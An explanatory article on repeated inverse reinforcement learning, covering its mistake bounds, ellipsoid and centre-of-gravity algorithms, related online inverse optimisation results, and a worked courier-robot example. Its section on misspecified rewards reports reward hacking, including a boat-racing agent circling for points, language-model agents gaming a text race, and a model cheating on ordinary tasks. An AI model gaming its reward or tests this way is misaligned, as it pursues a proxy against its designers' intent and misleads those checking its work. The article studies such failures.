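# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning with a designer and an agent who adjust to each other

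## What repeated inverse reinforcement learning is

Repeated inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical model of a machine that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks and learns from her corrections what she wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) introduced it. In each task the machine proposes a way to behave, and the person accepts the proposal if it is good enough. Otherwise the proposal surprises her, and she shows the machine what she would have done instead. The machine aims to surprise her as seldom as possible over the whole series.

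The machine is the agent, and the person is the designer. (Amin and colleagues call her "the human"; the word designer also covers the job of writing rewards, which becomes important once she starts to change them.)

### Rewards, policies and a courier robot

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting point, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state.

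*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was published at NIPS 2017, whose reviewers asked for a concrete example. An invented one is a courier robot that carries a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. It can go down a street of houses or across a lawn, each of which takes one step, or along a footpath, which takes two. It then reaches the door and stays there. Each step at the door earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

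A policy's occupancy vector lists the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. The first step after the start counts for 1 − γ, which is a half here, the next for a quarter, and so on, so the shares add up to 1. The entry for state s is (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^(t−1) · 1(s_t = s)], summed over steps t = 1, 2, …. A policy's value is the sum of each state's share times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy vector therefore have the same value under any reward.

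The designer also has two dislikes that nobody has explained to the robot. Her reward drops by 0.6 for each step of noise near homes and by 0.2 for each step across a lawn, whatever the parcel. These lasting preferences are her intrinsic reward, θ* = (−0.6, −0.2).

| Route | Share on street | Share on lawn | Share on footpath | Share at door | Value by delivery reward | Value with θ* added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
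| Street | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Footpath | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The street and the lawn tie for first place on the delivery reward alone, but the designer actually likes the lawn best and the street least.

### Why one task cannot reveal a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

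The courier example shows how many possible rewards can remain after one demonstration. Suppose the designer steers the robot herself and takes it across the lawn. An observer who knows the delivery reward, and trusts her to choose well, can draw only two conclusions. The lawn is at least as good as the street, so the lawn weight is no lower than the noise weight. It is also at least as good as the footpath, so 0.5 + 0.5 × (lawn weight) ≥ 0.25, which puts the lawn weight at −0.5 or above. If each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, about 47 percent of all possible pairs meet both conditions. These include the true pair, but also a noise weight of −0.25 with a lawn weight of −0.2, and a noise weight of 0.1 with a lawn weight of 0.3, which would mean that the designer likes driving the robot over the lawn.

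The general result has the same form. A policy π is optimal for a reward vector Y exactly when (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹Y ≥ 0 for every action a, where P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under the action, and I is the identity matrix. These inequalities are linear, so the rewards consistent with one observed policy form a flat-sided region, never a single point. The region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that reward makes all behaviour equally good.

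Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the forerunner of the 2017 paper, Amin and Singh (2016) separated out the part that comes only from the choice of units, which they called representational unidentifiability. Adding 5 to the reward of every state, or measuring in cents instead of dollars, changes no decision in any environment. They called the more serious kind experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards lead to the same behavior in the task at hand but different behavior in another. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a small reward at a square y on the way. The agent moves identically in both cases, and only a maze with different walls can reveal which reward it has.

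When a known task reward is added to the intrinsic reward, fewer differences between possible intrinsic rewards are harmless. Amin and colleagues proved in 2017 that two intrinsic rewards lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Rescaling the intrinsic reward can now change behaviour because the task reward has fixed units. A designer who minds noise twice as much, for example, will accept a longer delivery delay to avoid it.

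How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for copying a skill. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly accept a wrong reward if it helps imitation, but not if the aim is to learn a person's preferences.

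An agent that must handle new tasks needs something closer to the preferences themselves. Suppose the lawn is fenced off and the next parcel is less urgent, so each step at the door earns 0.6. An agent that has settled on the weights (−0.25, −0.2), which explain the first trip, values the street at 0.175 and the footpath at 0.15. It therefore takes the street, although under the true weights the street is worth 0 and the footpath 0.15.

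### When the written reward is wrong

Inferring rewards is useful because people often can't write down the right ones. The reward a designer writes is a proxy for the true reward, and it is misspecified when the behaviour that is best under the proxy is not best under the true reward.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect this goal. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

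The agent had learned the reward it was given very well, so this was not a failure of learning. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress on the way to a goal. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are "potential-based", meaning that each equals the discounted change in some fixed score of the agent's position, so that a closed circle gains nothing. The rewards for targets were not potential-based, and circling became optimal.

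Newer systems can fall into the same trap without any training on the game. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text version of the race, in which arrow tiles around a circuit pay out reward. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, even after noting the oscillation in its reasoning, and averaged 12.66 on a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42. The prompts did not state the goal, so the failure may have been simple confusion. To check this, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which was still well short of the intended behaviour. The problem also occurs outside toy grids. A November 2026 entry in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that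 Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs on ordinary tasks.

OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat included human demonstrations and human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and "a very small amount" of feedback might be enough. The 2017 model combines demonstrations and feedback, and is used to study how much of them an agent needs.

### The 2017 model

Amin and colleagues split the reward into two parts because detailed goals take a lot of tedious work to write, while abstract ones can lead to unexpected and unwanted behaviour. The task reward R is specific to the current task, and the agent knows it. The intrinsic reward θ* represents what the designer wants in every task but cannot spell out. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards completing a parallel park, while θ* covers the principles of good driving, including not boxing in the neighbours' cars.

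A task is a pair (E, R) of an environment and a task reward. The environment E contains the states, actions, starting distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor. Tasks may differ in their starting distribution, transition probabilities and task reward, and the agent knows E and R in advance. In every task, true value is measured by the sum θ* + R. The agent does not know θ* and starts with a candidate set of all the values it might have, each with entries between −1 and 1.

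Each task makes up one round. The agent proposes a policy, and the designer compares it with the best one:

loss = (θ* + R) · (η* − η)

Here η is the occupancy vector of the agent's policy, η* is that of the optimal policy, and the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the loss is at most a tolerance ε, she says nothing. If it is larger, the round counts as a mistake and she gives a demonstration, which reveals η* to the agent.

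In the courier example, let ε be 0.1. The paper allows rewards that depend on features of a state, such as noise, so the same two weights apply on any street map. Standing at the door is a third feature, whose intrinsic weight the robot knows to be zero. A robot that starts with no preference about noise or lawns rates the routes equally and might propose the street. The designer finds a loss of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, objects, and demonstrates the lawn route. The next day, the lawn is fenced and the parcel is less urgent. If the robot now estimates the noise and lawn weights as −0.25 and −0.2, it proposes the street again, with a loss of 0.15, and the designer demonstrates the footpath. That choice fits only a noise weight of −0.3 or below, which rules out the robot's estimate of −0.25.

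The designer seems to have little work to do. Amin and colleagues point out that she only has to say yes or no, and never has to give the exact loss. They also suggest that a bad policy she doesn't notice should not count as a mistake. This second argument is weaker than the first. It suits matters of taste, but if the robot wakes a neighbour at six in the morning, the neighbour loses sleep whether or not the designer finds out.

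The robot can also make few mistakes without learning θ*. If the same parcel goes to the same door every day, the robot can keep copying a single demonstration and learn nothing more about the weights after the first trip. Learning θ* to a stated accuracy is called identification, and the basic model does not guarantee it. Amin and colleagues instead prove an upper bound on the total number of mistakes, which holds however long the series runs and whatever tasks it contains. The paper is purely theoretical, and one of its reviewers regretted the lack of empirical results.

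### Where the model is one-sided

The designer responds to the agent in every round, but her preferences θ* and her tolerance never change. She always demonstrates the optimal policy for the current task, without making mistakes or choosing a demonstration because it would teach the agent more.

The tasks come from an outside source that Amin and colleagues call nature. Nature may be hostile and may choose each task based on what the agent has done so far. They assume this to prove worst-case results, not to describe a designer who sees the agent go wrong and changes the next reward to stop it.

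Under the split into θ* and R, R can be wrong only by leaving out the designer's lasting preferences, as in the noisy street example. The boat race fits badly, because the points for targets were a mistake specific to one game. To cancel them, θ* would have to contain a correction for CoastRunners, but θ* is supposed to hold only what the designer wants everywhere.

To make the exchange more mutual, Amin and colleagues suggested that future work combine repeated inverse reinforcement learning with a related model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the cooperative model, a person and an agent act in the same environment, and the person can actively clear up the agent's uncertainty. But that model had only one task, so the rewards remained ambiguous.

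The designer in the model doesn't change, but a person running a courier robot would. After a week of complaints about the street, she might add a noise penalty to the delivery reward, and perhaps set it too high. She might start objecting to routes she used to allow. The robot would then be learning from corrections that depend on what it did last week. Is the number of mistakes still bounded when both sides adjust, and which faults in a written reward does the exchange then repair?

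## How the agent learns from its mistakes

Amin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of mistakes using a method that keeps a shrinking set of possible preferences. Whether the bound still holds when the designer adjusts depends on which steps of the proof assume she does not, so this section starts with a designer who does not adjust.

### From policies to dot products

A policy's true value is the dot product of θ* + R with its occupancy vector, so a task amounts to a set of vectors, one for each policy, and the agent must pick the one with the largest dot product. Amin and colleagues prove their results in this simpler setting, which they call a linear bandit. Each option is a vector x of d numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and θ* also has d entries.

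The collection can be very large. For example, a robot with four actions in each of 20 states has about 1.1 trillion policies. But the bound on mistakes depends on d and ε, not on the number of options. The agent doesn't have to list the policies either, since ordinary planning finds the best one for any reward the agent can write down.

If every state has its own reward, d is the number of states minus one, because the agent can fix one reward at zero without changing any decision. If rewards depend on features, d is the number of features, however many states there are. In this case, Amin and colleagues divide each policy's feature totals by d to keep the vectors within the limit. That also divides every loss by d, so a tolerance of ε in the original units becomes ε/d. The courier robot has d = 2, with one entry for noise and one for lawns. Its shares need no rescaling because it is never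 in two kinds of place at once.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent keeps every value of θ* it still considers possible inside an ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched or squashed along some directions.

1. At the start, the agent wraps the smallest possible ellipsoid around the candidate set. If each entry of θ* can be anything from −1 to 1, this is a ball of radius √d around zero.
2. When a task arrives, the agent takes the ellipsoid's centre c as its working guess of θ* and proposes the option x with the largest (c + R) · x. (The published pseudocode leaves R out of this step, but the proof needs it.)
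3. If the designer accepts, the agent changes nothing.
4. If she objects, she shows the best option x*. The agent computes the difference v = x* − x and discards every candidate θ for which (θ − c) · v is negative.
5. Half an ellipsoid is not an ellipsoid, so the agent wraps the smallest new one around the half it kept. The centre of the new ellipsoid is its next guess.

The last step has an explicit formula, which Sébastien Bubeck derives in his textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014). Write the ellipsoid as all θ with (θ − c)ᵀH⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix H records its shape. For d of 2 or more, the update is

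c_new = c + (1/(d + 1)) · Hv / √(vᵀHv)

H_new = (d²/(d² − 1)) · (H − (2/(d + 1)) · HvvᵀH / (vᵀHv))

The agent therefore only has to store c and H, however many corrections it has received.

### Why the mistakes run out

Each mistake gives two inequalities. The designer objected, so x* beats x by more than ε under the true reward. The agent proposed x, so x was at least as good as x* under its guess:

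(θ* + R) · v > ε

(c + R) · v ≤ 0

Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels R and leaves (θ* − c) · v > ε. The agent discards only candidates θ for which (θ − c) · v is negative, so it never discards θ*. Because R cancels, this holds whatever task rewards nature chooses.

The agent also never discards a θ close to θ*. Any θ that it discards satisfies (θ* − θ) · v > ε. The absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1 for x and for x*, so they add up to at most 2 for v. A discarded θ must therefore differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry, so no cut removes any point from the box around θ* that extends ε/2 in each direction.

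After each mistake, the agent cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. By a standard lemma, the new ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one's. With d = 10, each mistake removes at least 4.4 percent of the volume.

A shrinking ellipsoid that must always contain a box of fixed size can only shrink so often. If θ* sits in a corner of the original cube, part of the box sticks out, but the part inside still holds a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid was a ball of radius √d, and volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. After M mistakes, then, M/(2(d + 1)) is at most d ln(4√d/ε), which gives

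M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is 1,064 mistakes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) applies the same argument to rewards that vary with a known description of the situation. The unknown is a table of weights that turns the description into a reward. The proof again shows that the true table and a small ball around it stay inside the ellipsoid.

### What no agent can avoid

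Amin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm, even a randomized one, makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes on some series of tasks. In their proof, an adversary chooses tasks with two options, a vector of zeros and a vector with a single 1 in position j, so the agent only has to judge whether entry j of θ* + R is positive.

Suppose each entry of θ* is a random number between −1 and 1. In the first phase, R is zero and nature asks about each entry in turn. The agent can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. The replies show the sign of each entry, except for entries within ε of zero. In the second phase, nature sets R to −1/2 for the positive entries and 1/2 for the negative ones. Each entry of θ* + R now lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the agent must guess again. Each further phase halves this range, until it is about as small as ε.

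The proof counts at least d/4 expected mistakes per phase, for about log₂(2/(5ε)) phases. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means two phases and 5 mistakes. The construction doesn't depend on the simplified setting, since a decision process with d + 1 states and two actions can reproduce it. (An agent that chose its own tasks could ask about all the entries at once, and would need only about log(1/ε) demonstrations.)

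Most of the gap between 5 and 1,064 comes from the last step of the algorithm, where the agent draws a new ellipsoid around the half it has kept, which brings back candidates it had just ruled out.

### Cutting through the centre of gravity

The agent can instead keep the exact candidate set and use its centre of gravity as the guess. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, on each side. Each mistake therefore removes at least that share of the candidates in any number of dimensions, compared with 4.4 percent for the ellipsoid when d = 10.

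The rest of the proof carries over. The cube of candidates has volume 2^d at the start, and the part of the surviving box inside it always contains a smaller box with sides of ε/2. So (1 − 1/e)^M · 2^d is at least (ε/2)^d, and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ d ln(4/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/e)) ≈ 2.18 · d · ln(4/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the ellipsoid bound is 1,064 mistakes and the centre-of-gravity bound is 80. Amin and colleagues do not give the centre-of-gravity bound, but it follows directly from their argument and Grünbaum's theorem. It grows with d and ε in the same way as the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The gap between the ellipsoid and centre-of-gravity bounds widens as d grows. With d = 1,000 and the same ε, they are about 14.3 million and 8,000 mistakes, respectively.

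### Two mistakes by the courier robot

The courier example is small enough to work through by hand, again with a tolerance of 0.1. The true weights are still (−0.6, −0.2), and the robot starts with the whole square from −1 to 1, whose centre is (0, 0).

On the first morning the grass is wet, so the task reward is R = (0.1, 0), which gives the street a bonus of 0.1 per step. The street has the vector (0.5, 0) and the lawn (0, 0.5). Both routes reach the door at the same time, so the delivery reward does not affect the comparison. The next day the street is closed and the errand is not urgent, so the robot can cross the lawn, with vector (0, 0.5), or wait at the depot, with vector (0, 0). Mud lowers the reward for the lawn by 0.1 per step, so R = (0, −0.1).

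| Day | Robot's guess | Values by that guess | True values | Loss | Candidates it keeps | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Street 0.05, lawn 0 | Street −0.25, lawn −0.10 | 0.15 | Lawn weight at least the noise weight | (−1/3, 1/3) |
| 2 | (−1/3, 1/3) | Lawn 0.12, wait 0 | Lawn −0.15, wait 0 | 0.15 | Lawn weight at most 1/3 | (−0.56, −0.11) |

The first correction cuts the square along its diagonal and leaves a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The average of the corners is (−1/3, 1/3), so the robot now believes that the designer likes driving over lawns. The second correction cuts that triangle at a lawn weight of 1/3. The new corners are (−1, −1), (−1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), and their average is about (−0.56, −0.11). The two corrections have reduced the area from 4 to 2 and then to 0.89.

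After two mistakes the robot handles both of these tasks correctly. It also gets the earlier fenced-lawn day, when each step at the door earned 0.6, right. It now values the street at 0.02 and the footpath at 0.15, so it takes the footpath. It hasn't identified the weights, since its candidates still include a noise weight of 0.3. But it can make at most 16 mistakes in all, and it has already made two.

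The ellipsoid formula happens to give the same two centres, so a robot using it would have made the same proposals. But its final ellipse has an area of 3.72, more than four times the area of the triangle.

Both rules also keep weights that the demonstration could rule out. The robot could keep only the weights under which the demonstration is at least as good as its own proposal once R is included ((θ + R) · v ≥ 0). This never keeps more than the central cut does, and it keeps the same box around θ*, so the bounds still hold. In the example, it would leave an area of 0.5 and a guess of (−0.67, −0.23), which is much closer to the truth.

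### A demonstration need not be optimal

The proof uses the demonstration's optimality only once, to get (θ* + R) · v > ε. Any demonstration that beats the agent's proposal by more than ε gives the same inequality. The cut, the surviving box and both bounds then follow as before, so the designer doesn't have to be an expert at the task.

Suppose there is also a back lane on the first morning, with the vector (0.1, 0.1), which takes just as long. Its true value is −0.07, better than the lawn's −0.10, but the designer has forgotten about it and shows the robot the lawn. The lawn is still better than the street by 0.15, so the robot makes the same cut and learns something true. If she showed a route that was worse than the robot's, the cut could remove θ*, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

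If the demonstration is better by some smaller margin m, the agent still keeps θ*, but the box it is guaranteed to keep shrinks to m/2 in each direction. The bounds then hold with m in place of ε. They depend on m only logarithmically, so halving m adds about 15 mistakes to the 80.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about a closely related problem. For a medical resident to learn from an attending physician, the physician's choices need only be at least as good as the resident's, by the physician's standards. But this is a weaker result, because the resident then gets close to what the physician did, which may not be the best treatment. Likewise, if the courier robot's designer never thinks of the back lane, she may never object to the robot crossing the lawn, and it can go on doing so for years.

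The agent's total loss depends on how the designer reacts. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) studied users who pick something at least as good as anything on a short list of suggestions. They still measured loss against the best option of all. If the system makes only one suggestion, the user can accept it and the system learns nothing. Even with two suggestions, they constructed cases in which any algorithm's total loss grows exponentially with d, until the number of rounds limits it. The 2017 model avoids this problem by assuming that the designer always notices a loss above ε and can show the agent something better.

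### Counting mistakes or adding up losses

A bound on mistakes ignores every loss of ε or less. If ε is at least 0.09, the designer never corrects a robot that loses 0.09 on each delivery, yet she loses 90 over a thousand deliveries. Online inverse linear optimisation, a related field, counts these small losses too. A learner recommends an option, sees which option an expert picks, and tries to keep its total loss small over all rounds. The expert shows her choice after every recommendation, not only after a bad one. Gollapudi and colleagues were thinking of route planners such as Google Maps, which have data on the road a driver took but not on the reason.

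Their work contains the published result closest to the centre-of-gravity bound. Over T rounds, their method enlarges the candidate set by 1/T in every direction and guesses from the centre of gravity of the enlarged set. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), by Shinsaku Sakaue and three co-authors, explains that every round with a loss of 1/T or more then shrinks the enlarged set by a constant factor, so the total loss is of order d log T. With ε in place of 1/T, the argument is nearly the same as the one for mistakes.

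A total that grows with log T has no upper limit, but several papers in 2026 removed the logarithm. One of them, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026), uses weighted voting. In its simplest form, the method covers the possible preferences with a fine grid of candidates, and each candidate votes for every option that is nearly optimal under it. The agent proposes the option with the most voting weight. After a demonstration, it deletes the candidates that did not vote for the demonstrated option, and doubles the weight of those that voted for it but not for the agent's proposal. The total weight of the candidates never rises, because the agent's proposal had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated option. But the weight of the candidate nearest the true preferences doubles with every mistake and cannot exceed the total, so the agent can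 make only a limited number of mistakes.

Applied to the 2017 model, this argument limits the agent to at most d log₂(4/ε) mistakes, or 53 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, which is a smaller limit than the centre-of-gravity method gives. However, it requires a grid of 40^10 candidates, about ten quadrillion, which is too many to run in practice. It also requires near-optimal demonstrations, because a worse one might score poorly under the correct candidate, which would then be excluded from the vote.

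Cai and colleagues then reached the same order of total loss with very little computation. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result with no human input after the first prompt. Sakaue (2026) reduced the total loss to order √d in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, but the method is very slow. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) achieved order √d with a fast method in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. No method can do better than order √d, because an adversary can offer two opposite options along each of d directions, and the learner has to guess every time.

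| Method | Total loss, up to a constant | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Gollapudi and colleagues, enlarged set | d log T | About d⁵T³ |
| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* | d log T | About d², plus a projection |
| Dewasurendra | d | Exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | About d² |
| Sakaue | √d | Exponential in d |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | About d² log T on average |

These totals assume that the hidden vector has length at most 1, whereas θ* in the 2017 model can be as long as √d. With an adjustment for this and the same cancellation of R, Gupta and colleagues' method keeps the combined loss of all mistakes below 12.75d, or 127.5 for d = 10. Since each mistake has a loss of more than 0.1, this allows at most 1,275 mistakes. The centre-of-gravity method allows at most 80, but each could have a loss of up to 4, for a total of 320. A designer who mainly wants to avoid interruptions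 is therefore better served by the centre of gravity, and one who worries about damage by the newer method.

Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proved a finite bound on mistakes even when the tolerance is dropped and any difference from the expert's choice counts as one. The bound holds when the options come from whole-number constraints and the best option is always unique. Some set of weights then separates the right choice from every other by a fixed margin, which takes the place of the tolerance ε. As in the 2017 algorithm, the learner updates only after a mistake. Routes measured in whole blocks would meet the conditions for this bound, but discounted occupancy vectors generally don't.

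Contextual search is another related problem, in which the learner estimates a hidden value and is told only whether its estimate was too high or too low. The questions in the lower-bound proof are of this kind. In contextual search, the learner knows in advance which direction each question tests, so it can aim to split the candidates evenly, but an agent in repeated inverse reinforcement learning learns the direction v only when the demonstration arrives, so it must rely on Grünbaum's theorem. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, Sakaue (2026) showed that when each answer in contextual search is wrong with probability p, the best possible total error is of order √d/(1 − 2p)².

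### What the better bound costs to compute

An ellipsoid update takes about d² arithmetic operations. Finding an exact centre of gravity is much harder. *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) notes that it takes little computation in up to three dimensions but is hard in general. The table gives Cai and colleagues' estimate of d⁵T³ operations per round for Gollapudi's method, which is about 10^14 when d = 10 and T = 1,000.

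The agent has less to compute in the 2017 model because the candidate set changes only after a mistake. With d = 10, the agent has to find at most 80 new centres, and the set never has more than 100 flat sides: 20 from the cube and one from each cut.

The agent can also use an approximate centre, estimated by a random walk inside the set. A theorem of Bertsimas and Vempala, reproduced in *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), shows that if the set is rescaled to have a variance of 1 in every direction, a cut passing within 1/(2e), or about 0.18, of the true centre still removes at least 18 percent of the volume. With errors of that size at every step, the upper limit for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 rises from 80 mistakes to 181, still far below the ellipsoid method's 1,064.

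### Learning from single runs

So far, the designer has revealed a whole occupancy vector. In practice, she would show a single run, which can be misleading when chance affects the outcome. Amin and colleagues adapted the algorithm to learn from single runs.

A policy's total reward on one run depends partly on luck, so the designer judges single actions. She objects if the agent, in some state s, takes an action that would lower its expected total reward by more than ε even if it acted optimally from then on. Any policy that takes such an action in s has an expected total reward more than ε below the best possible when it starts from s, so the earlier proof applies with s as the starting state.

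She then takes over in the state where the agent went wrong. If she restarted from the beginning, she might never reach that state. Her run could also collect less reward on average than the agent's, because looking only at runs with a visible error biases the comparison. She continues for ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, rounded up, after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. For the courier robot, this is 10 steps.

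A single unlucky run could still point the wrong way and make the agent discard θ*. The agent therefore averages a batch of n corrections before making a cut. Its guess stays the same while it collects the batch, so it may repeat an error many times, and each repetition counts as a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is of order (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), apart from smaller logarithmic terms.

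The batch size n printed in the theorem is too small for its own proof. The proof's inequality requires n to be about 288 ln(2/δ′)/ε², where δ′ is the allowed chance of failure per cut, but the theorem has 1/32 in place of 288. Correcting this doesn't change the order of the bound, but the bound is large in practice. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the corrected batch is about 313,000 runs, and with up to 1,306 cuts the bound is roughly 400 million mistakes. Using the centre of gravity lowers the bound to about 25 million.

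No designer will give that many demonstrations. But the agent needs to average over demonstrations only because actions can have random results. Where the results are predictable, as on the courier's streets, a single run shows the occupancy vector almost exactly, and the agent can make a cut after every correction.

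## Choosing tasks that reveal the designer's preferences

An agent that doesn't choose its tasks can limit its mistakes, but it may never learn θ*, because the tasks may not test what it doesn't know. Amin and colleagues also studied an agent that chooses its own tasks. In this version, the designer demonstrates every task, and the agent tries to identify θ* from as few demonstrations as possible.

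### What there is to learn

Two intrinsic rewards θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every task (E, R). This holds exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state. No demonstration can distinguish equivalent rewards, and an agent can act optimally in every task without distinguishing them.

If θ and θ′ differ by a constant c, no task separates them. A policy's shares of time add up to 1, so adding c to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by c and leaves their order unchanged. If θ − θ′ is not constant, set the task reward R to −θ′. Every state is then worth zero under θ′, so all policies are optimal, but under θ some state i is worth less than some state j. Let the agent have two actions in i, one that stays there and one that moves to j for good. Staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so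 this task separates the two rewards.

The agent can therefore fix the reward of one reference state at zero and search for the others.

### Seven tasks for any number of states

Amin and colleagues proved that an agent that can choose any task can learn every entry of θ* to within ε from about log₂(1/ε) demonstrations. Their proof uses the same environment in every task, with a random starting state. In every state except the reference state, one action keeps the designer where she is and the other moves her to the reference state, which she cannot leave and where the total reward is zero. She stays in state s if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Her occupancy vector shows whether she stayed, because a state she leaves at once has a share of zero.

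Each demonstration thus shows, for every state at once, whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s). The agent sets −R(s) to the midpoint of the range still possible for θ*(s), so each demonstration halves that range. The ranges start at −1 to 1, so after k tasks the midpoints are within 2^(−k) of the true values, however many states there are. For ε = 0.01, seven tasks are enough, since 2^(−7) is about 0.008.

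In a courier version of this search, the robot starts either on a noisy street or on a lawn, and can stay there or go to a quiet yard worth zero. The task gives a reward for each step the robot stays at its starting place. The true weights are still −0.6 for noise and −0.2 for lawns.

| Task | Payment on street | Designer's choice | Range for noise weight | Payment on lawn | Designer's choice | Range for lawn weight |
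|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Leave | −1 to 0 | 0 | Leave | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Leave | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Stay | −0.75 to −0.5 | 0.25 | Stay | −0.25 to 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | Stay | −0.625 to −0.5 | 0.125 | Leave | −0.25 to −0.125 |
| 5 | 0.563 | Leave | −0.625 to −0.563 | 0.188 | Leave | −0.25 to −0.188 |
| 6 | 0.594 | Leave | −0.625 to −0.594 | 0.219 | Stay | −0.219 to −0.188 |
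| 7 | 0.609 | Stay | −0.609 to −0.594 | 0.203 | Stay | −0.203 to −0.188 |

The final midpoints are −0.602 and −0.195.

An agent that knows θ* this well can also do well in tasks it has never seen. If every entry of its estimate is within ε of the true value, its loss in any task is at most 2ε. This follows from the same reasoning that showed the ellipsoid algorithm doesn't cut into the box around θ*.

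The search needs so few demonstrations because each one contains an answer for every state. A run from one starting point would contain only one answer, so with ten unknown entries the agent would need 70 runs instead of seven demonstrations.

### Asking the designer for her price

In slides on the 2017 work, Amin and colleagues raised an objection to this result. The designer in effect has to judge how much reward would make an outcome acceptable, but the model was motivated by the difficulty people have in stating their rewards. Someone who can say that noise is worth bearing for a reward of 0.609 a step, but not for 0.594, could almost write down the weight herself.

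The paper contains a partial defence, since the agent only observes behaviour and never asks for a number, and choosing between two options is usually easier than giving one. But the search is designed to make the choices harder as it goes on. In the sixth task, staying on the street and leaving it differ by only 0.006 a step, and few people could tell which they preferred.

Errors on such close choices have a limited effect on the estimate. Suppose the designer chooses wrongly only when the two options differ by at most δ. If the final range for a weight doesn't contain the true value, the end nearest the true value came from a wrong answer, so it is within δ of that value. After seven tasks the estimate is off by at most δ + 0.008. If the designer can't distinguish differences below 0.1, the agent therefore learns her weights to within about 0.11, and asking more questions would barely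 improve the estimate.

In 2016, Amin and Singh had found a way to do without payments. Their agent changes only the environment. It finds the designer's favourite state by a knockout tournament, in which she compares many pairs of states in each experiment, and then finds her least favourite in the same way. For every other state, it offers her a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. A binary search on α places each state on a scale from worst to best. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on that scale, this takes at most 26 experiments, ten for each tournament and six for the gambles. The designer has to judge risks instead of prices, which isn't obviously easier. Amin and Singh also thought it unrealistic that an agent could change the environment at will.

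### When only the task reward can vary

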